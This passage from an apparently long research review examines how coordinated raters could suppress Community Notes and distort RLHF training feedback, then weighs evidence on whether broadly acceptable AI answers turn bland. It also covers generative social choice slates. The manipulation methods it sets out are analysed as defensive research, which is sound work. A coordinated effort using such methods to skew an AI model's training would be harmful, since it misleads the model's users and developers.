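Raters who targeted only one side's notes would be easier to detect, because fewer notes from that side would appear. When these raters made up about 20 percent of the total, the algorithm published none of the targeted side's deserving notes, while the other side's notes were largely unaffected. A smaller hostile group was enough if raters were polarised or mostly chose to rate notes from one side. Depending on these conditions, between 5 and 19 percent of raters could suppress 90 percent of the targeted side's deserving notes.

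These simulations show what could happen on X, not what has happened. The simulated hostile raters could tell exactly which notes deserved publication, which real people can't. The researchers also gave every rater and note a viewpoint on a single line, as X's formula does. This makes the simulation an easy test for the algorithm, since real opinions are more complicated. Selvam and colleagues also worked entirely in simulation, so their study isn't evidence of an observed attack either.

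### Comparing false and blocked agreement

The two studies measure different things, so their results do not show that blocking notes is much harder than promoting them. Twelve percent of the roughly 1.15 million raters in X's data by June 2025 would be about 138,000 people, but that figure is for a failure of the whole system, whereas promoting a single note took fewer than ten ratings. Selvam and colleagues also found that a handful of ratings could push many published notes back below the threshold. X makes this slightly harder by letting some published notes keep their status until their score falls a little further, and it locks the status of every note after two weeks.

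Blocking agreement requires less deception than faking it, which takes accounts that appear to come from opposing sides. Members of one side can block agreement just by withholding their approval, and an observer may be unable to tell them from sincere holdouts. Partisans who always reject corrections to their own side's posts could have the same effect without intending sabotage.

X uses solicited ratings to check notes. This check can withhold a note whose support looks false, but it does not publish a note that hostile raters have suppressed. X could find suppressed notes with the same ratings by looking for notes that score much higher among the people it asked than among everyone else. It would still have to decide how many solicited ratings are enough to overrule a larger number of unsolicited ones.

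Both weaknesses arise because X learns about people only from their ratings. It infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, so accounts can build a misleading history. It infers reliability from agreement with past verdicts, so raters can appear reliable by rating honestly except on the notes they want to block, or by becoming numerous enough to change the verdicts. Polis also infers groups from votes, so coordinated participants might create or distort a group in the same way.

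X could check the viewpoints it has inferred for raters by asking a random sample of them about their politics. However, raters can lie in a survey too, and some would not want a social media company to record their political views. Selecting raters at random avoids these problems because it limits an attacker's influence even if X knows nothing about anyone's politics.

### What carries over to AI training

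Developers usually recruit and pay the people who rate answers for RLHF, and decide which answers each person sees. Recruited raters therefore can't all choose to rate the same answer in order to promote it, as volunteers can on Community Notes, but they can still rate their assigned answers dishonestly. Most probably have little reason to influence a model they may never use.

Pairwise comparisons make exaggeration less obvious because raters only say which answer they prefer. Raters can still exaggerate by choosing too consistently. If someone with a mild preference chooses one kind of answer 99 percent of the time instead of 61 percent, the Bradley–Terry formula treats that preference as ten times as strong.

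*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average welfare can reward raters for misreporting their preferences when they judge their assigned examples. In the paper's example for MaxMin-RLHF, one rater values answers *a* and *b* at 0.5 and 0.75, while another values them at 0.5 and 0.375. The method selects *a*. If the first rater pretends to dislike a feature of *a* that they don't care about, their apparent value for *a* falls to 0, and the method selects *b* instead.

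In one constructed case, a single dishonest rater causes the average-welfare method to replace an excellent answer with one that is nearly worthless to everyone. Preventing raters from ever gaining by lying can reduce welfare just as much. A proof using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any training method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of raters, or 1 percent with 100 raters.

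One proposed compromise describes each rater by how much weight they put on various features of an answer, and takes the median weight for each feature. An extreme report then has little more effect than a moderate one. Some incentive to lie remains because the method must estimate the weights from a limited number of comparisons, but the guaranteed limit on what a rater can gain by lying halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons. The guarantee holds only if developers can vary each feature independently, which may be unrealistic for features such as brevity and completeness.

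Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that their method approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow, but the proof assumes that the median is close to the average. That assumption fails when opinions are lopsided. If 55 percent of raters slightly like a feature and 45 percent strongly dislike it, the median reflects the view of the 55 percent, however many raters there are. In such cases, the method resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly the minority objects.

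Methods that infer groups from ratings could be vulnerable to manipulation, as Community Notes is. MaxMin-RLHF sorts raters by their choices and then optimizes for the group with the lowest reward, so a few coordinated raters might be able to pass as a distinct and dissatisfied group. Developers could reduce this risk by defining the groups before collecting ratings and recruiting members of each at random.

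Recruitment offers no protection against manipulation when developers train on feedback from volunteers, because users decide when to click a thumbs-up button and campaigners could organise them to do so. X trained its Community Writer on what raters had found helpful, so manipulated ratings could affect the notes it writes in future as well as the notes the raters judged.

Paid surveys may also become less reliable once their results matter. PARETO's participants had little reason to exaggerate, because their ratings did not determine any chatbot's answers. A developer could test whether higher stakes lead to exaggeration by telling a random half of participants that their ratings will help set a default answer, then checking whether they give more extreme ratings than the other half. Keeping the scoring rule secret would make exaggeration harder, but it would also prevent people from checking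 how the developer had weighed their objections. A public explanation of the rule is part of what would make the answer legitimate to those who dislike it.

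## Evidence on whether broadly accepted answers are bland

An answer that nobody objects to may also be one that nobody finds useful. People who call such answers bland can mean four different things:

- *Vagueness*: the answer rules out very little. Almost anyone can agree that immigration policy should be "fair and effective".
- *Refusal to take a position*: the answer may set out the arguments in detail, but it reaches no conclusion.
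- *False balance*: the answer gives a weak case the same space and respect as a strong one.
- *Sameness*: many answers, from one model or several, resemble one another. Each may be specific and opinionated, so the problem appears only when someone compares them.

Fixing one fault in an answer can leave another in place or make it worse. For example, an answer that describes two opposing policies precisely avoids vagueness, but it takes no position and may be falsely balanced.

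### When nobody objects and nobody is pleased

The example of the 100 users shows how maximin can select a bland answer. Maximin picks R over Q because group C rates Q lower, although every user gives R only 0.5, or "neither agree nor disagree" on the PARETO survey's scale.

Suppose the developer adds a more concrete compromise, T, which scores 0.6 with A, 0.65 with B and 0.55 with C. Every user prefers T to R, and maximin now selects T. R won earlier partly because the list of candidates was poor. But adding better candidates doesn't always help. If T were not available, maximin would still select R over an answer that scored 0.8 with A and B and 0.45 with C, even though that answer's average of about 0.75 would be higher than any other here.

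Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether R is vague or makes two precise proposals, only one of which users like. They also need people's comments or a separate measure of quality.

### Comments on balanced answers

PARETO's participants had to explain what they liked or disliked about each answer. Stray and colleagues used language models and manual sorting to identify common reasons, then had a model mark which of these reasons each explanation gave. They did this only for answers that a participant clearly liked (an average rating of at least 0.75) or clearly disliked (0.25 or less).

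| | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 7% | 14% | 4% |
| Of these, criticised for false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| Of these, criticised for poor clarity | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Of these, criticised as generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Liked | 37% | 34% | 42% |
| Of these, praised for taking a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |

Few readers disliked balanced answers, but those who did were more likely to complain of false balance, generic content or poor clarity than readers who disliked default or one-sided answers. Out of every 1,000 readers, about 4 disliked a balanced answer and complained of false balance, the same number as for default answers. About 7 disliked a balanced answer and called it generic, compared with 11 for default answers and 17 for one-sided ones. For each of the three kinds, 7 or 8 disliked the answer and complained of poor clarity.

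The false-balance figures are also uncertain. Participants rated roughly 3,700 balanced answers and disliked about 150, so the 10 percent is only about 15 comments. The difference from default answers could be due to chance. The model probably mislabelled some comments too, since a one-sided answer can hardly be falsely balanced. The difference in clarity is too large to explain in these ways. It may come from the format, since each balanced answer had to fit an opening, two arguments and a closing into 150 words, while a one-sided answer could use all 150 for one argument.

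The clearest drawback of balanced answers is that they don't take a position. People who liked a default answer were about twice as likely to praise it for taking a reasoned stance as people who liked a balanced one. One participant liked an answer from Grok about gun control because it didn't try to "sugar-coat" its conclusion. Another rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the issue does not have two sides.

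These comments may understate how bland readers found the answers, because a bland answer should get middling ratings. About 54 percent of the ratings of balanced answers fell between the two cut-offs, and Stray and colleagues did not sort the comments that accompanied them. Sorting those comments would better test whether readers found the answers dull.

Outside judges found the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than those by amateur mediators. This is some evidence against the charge of vagueness, though a clear statement can still avoid the disputed point.

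### Support without substance

Vague wording can win support, so a system that rewards support alone may encourage vagueness. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) measured the quality of policy statements separately from their popularity. In their study, 44 US university students wrote proposals on the minimum wage and on whether companies should favour domestic applicants. A language model used interviews with 90 people to predict how far each of them would support a proposal. The students could revise their proposals as often as they liked, and those who gained the most support won a $50 bonus.

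Half of the design concerned what the students could learn about the 90 people. One group could hear recordings of interviewees explaining their views, while a control group saw only the distribution of predicted support. Ravi and colleagues scored each statement with the formula

Q = V × (S/3 + J/2 + P)/3,

where V is 1 for a genuine proposal and 0 otherwise, S is specificity from 0 to 3, J is justification from 0 to 2, and P is 1 if the statement acknowledges other perspectives and 0 if not. A language model assigned the scores, after the researchers had checked it against two human coders on 12 statements.

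Predicted support rose from about 50 percent to between 70 and 75 percent both for students who heard the recordings and for the control group. The average quality score was 0.46 for students who heard the recordings and 0.35 for the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. One student in the control group described making a statement neutral by "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning".

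Agora therefore shows that statements of different quality can win similar support, but it provides little evidence about vagueness. The students who heard the recordings wrote statements that were hardly more specific than the other group's (1.68 and 1.57), so the study could not show whether more specific proposals lose support. About four fifths of the difference in quality came from acknowledging other perspectives, which 59 percent of the statements did in one group and 31 percent in the other.

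The published results also don't show how much support a proposal loses when it becomes more specific. Ravi and colleagues saved every draft, so they could estimate this by comparing successive versions of the same proposal. The estimate would depend on the model's predictions, which matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 percent of the time on the original questions. In addition, the students were trying to raise total support rather than the support of the least satisfied person.

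### Neutral prose from ordinary training

Many people get the impression that AI is bland from the chatbots they already use. Those chatbots came from ordinary preference training, not training for broad acceptability, so their faults are only indirect evidence of what training for broad acceptability would produce.

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Meta had the model imitate good answers, selected its better attempts, and then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on people's choices between answers. Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured each version's internal activity along a direction that separates tweets by Republican members of Congress from those by Democrats. The scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 before training and from −0.01 to 0.39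 afterwards, less than a quarter of the original range.

The text of the answers also changed. The earlier version completed a sentence about abortion access by calling it "a right, not a privilege", and one about Medicare for All by predicting a disaster. The trained version called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic", listed arguments for and against, and described Medicare for All neutrally. The two versions gave similar advice on how to cook a steak.

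The comparison exaggerates how much preference training narrowed the model's views, although the result looks like a refusal to take positions. The earlier version was trained only to continue text, so it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. Training a model to act as an assistant would end that behavior whatever its developers thought about neutrality. Tam also found the partisan direction using the trained version, and cautions that the earlier version's scores may not measure partisanship. The direction was still present after training, and Tam argues that the model could produce partisan text again if, for example, a user's apparent politics activated it.

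Models can also make people's own writing more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini. Heavy use of the model was associated with an increase of nearly 70 percent in essays that stayed neutral. But participants decided how much to use the model, and the 27 who used it heavily may have done so because they had no strong opinion and were more willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem.

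A second test by Abdulhai and colleagues avoids that problem differently, by comparing how people and models revised the same essays. In 2021, 86 students wrote about self-driving cars and revised their drafts after expert feedback. Three newer models then revised the same drafts using the same feedback. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions, while the models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in a common direction, even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. A model asked to fix the grammar changed this to say that the benefits did outweigh the drawbacks, but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

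### Whether models have become alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, review evidence that language models narrow style, perspective and reasoning. They attribute part of this to initial training, which favours likely continuations over unusual ones, and cite evidence that RLHF reduces variety further. In their view, models converge on the norms of wealthy, English-speaking populations rather than on a neutral centre. Answers can therefore be similar without being broadly acceptable.

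*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) makes the best-known claim that AI models give similar answers. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They concluded that restoring variety would require developers to change how they train models.

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues disputed this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* When they repeated the test with 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of answers compared time to a river and 13.6 percent to a weaver, with many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, the figures were 90.2 and 3.3 percent. So the two-cluster description is wrong, but mainly because a single metaphor dominates.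 Of the 12 topics they tried, time also drew some of the least varied answers.

Their more important criticism is about the baseline. Jiang and colleagues scored the similarity of pairs of answers, with 1 meaning the same, and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. That threshold looked extreme because answers to unrelated prompts typically scored about 0.11. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of such pairs scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61 percent of all pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. A fairer comparison therefore still shows some convergence, but much less than the original figures suggested.

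Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale but suspected that AI had written most of them. They also found that rewording the prompt, such as by asking for something original, made answers more varied by several measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 percent to about 34 percent, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. They do not claim to have settled whether models are too alike.

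Even if models are too alike, trying to please everyone may not be the cause. For example, there are no opposing groups to satisfy when a model writes a metaphor about time. Any rule that picks one default answer also gives every user the same text, whether that answer is the majority's favourite (P) or the maximin answer (R).

Answers that aim for broad acceptability could become repetitive if they all followed the same formula. A reader could find the formula fair once but tiresome after fifty questions. PARETO's survey could not detect this. All of its balanced answers had the same four-part plan, but each participant saw only four answers of randomly chosen kinds, so only about 8 percent would have seen more than one balanced answer.

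### Asking for more than acceptance

Developers can address vagueness directly by rejecting drafts that are not specific enough and choosing the most acceptable of the rest. Ravi and colleagues suggest showing writers a quality score alongside predicted support, and a developer could set a minimum for such a score. But if the only answer acceptable to everyone is vague, the minimum could rule it out. If R fell below the minimum, maximin would choose Q from the original three answers, and C's approval would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. Requiring specific answers can therefore weaken the protection maximin is meant to provide.

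Another remedy is to ask whether people prefer an answer over the status quo, such as the model's default answer. Suppose the default scores 0.6 with A, 0.4 with B and 0.3 with C. R would make A worse off by 0.1, while Q would make A and B better off and leave C where it was. A rule that maximises the smallest gain would choose Q. For a policy statement, researchers could ask people to choose between the proposal and current law, which would show when a statement proposes nothing.

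This comparison favours whoever already benefits from the current answer. If that answer were P, any change to Q or R would leave A worse off, so the same rule would keep P even though all 45 users in B and C rank it last. A developer could avoid this by comparing answers with a refusal instead, but that would favour users who want the model to stay silent on a subject.

### Showing several positions

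A system can also avoid a weak compromise by presenting several definite positions. This suits people who want to understand a dispute, and it partly answers Mouffe's objection that consensus hides conflict. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) developed a method for choosing a set of statements, called a *slate*, so that each sizeable group with a shared view is entitled to one of them.

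Suppose there are n people and k statements. Fish and colleagues match n/k people to each statement and call the slate representative if there is no group for which all of the following hold:

- The group has at least n/k members.
- Some possible statement exists that every member would rate at a level θ or higher.
- Every member rates the statement matched to them below θ.

They call this standard *balanced justified representation*. With 100 people and five statements, it protects groups of 20 or more. A simple process achieves it if a model can write the best possible statement for a given aim and predict people's ratings perfectly:

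1. Write the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people not yet matched, is as high as possible.
2. Match the 20 people who like it most to that statement, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

This works for any group of at least 20 people who would all rate some statement at θ or higher. At the start of the first round in which the process sets aside one of them, the whole group is still available, so there is a statement that at least 20 people would rate at θ or higher. The process chooses a statement at least as good by that measure, so the member it sets aside must rate the chosen statement at θ or higher. The group is therefore guaranteed at least one satisfied member, but the others may be matched to statements they like less.

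The process is a form of maximin applied to 20 people at a time. Applied to everyone at once, it would be a search for what Fish and colleagues call a lowest common denominator. They also show why adding up each person's ratings of all the statements on a slate can produce a bland slate. Suppose a slate for two people has room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both people rate each of two vague statements 2. The vague pair gives each person a total of 4, while the specific pair gives each a total of 3. Balanced justified representation selects the specific pair because it is based on how well one statement represents each person.

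A smaller slate leaves more compromise. If the 100 users in the earlier example could have only two answers instead of three, the process would match 50 members of A to P, then choose R as the answer that best protects the remaining 50 people. B's 30 members are too few to claim one of the two places, so they would get R, which they rate at 0.5, instead of Q, which they rate at 0.8.

### A test on abortion

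A later version of the paper describes a trial in which Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024. GPT-4o wrote the statements and predicted the participants' ratings, with an average error of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers had prepared a filter for drafts that took no stance, such as one that only called abortion sensitive and controversial, but no draft triggered it. Three of the five final statements were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

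Another 100 people then rated how well each statement captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers matched 20 people to each statement so as to maximize the average rating, which was 5.31. Of the 100 people, 84 felt that their assigned statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than "well" represented.

The high figures show that five definite statements can cover most people's views on a divisive subject, but they are weaker evidence for the voting method. GPT-4o also wrote a slate from a single prompt containing everyone's opinions, and that slate scored 5.15, with 78 people in the top two categories. Because the researchers matched people to statements after seeing their ratings, either slate would do better than a single statement shown to everybody. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74.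 People also rated how well a statement matched their own view, not whether they would accept an answer that included the other four.

### How much space each position gets

A slate of statements can create false balance if it gives a rare view as much space as a common one. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, gives the example of nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Two statements of equal length would represent everyone, but the paper calls such a slate potentially "highly misleading". Its method limits the total length and divides it in proportion to support, so the common opinion gets 90 percent of the words. In a 150-word chatbot answer, the other opinion would get 15 words, barely enough to state it.

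Giving each view space in proportion to how many people hold it corrects a false impression of what people believe, but not of what the evidence supports, so a developer would still have to check facts separately.

Chooi and colleagues point out that a slate can represent minorities even if no single statement in it expresses common ground. A slate therefore suits a chatbot explaining the abortion debate, but people who need a single text still have to decide how much clarity to give up for wider agreement.
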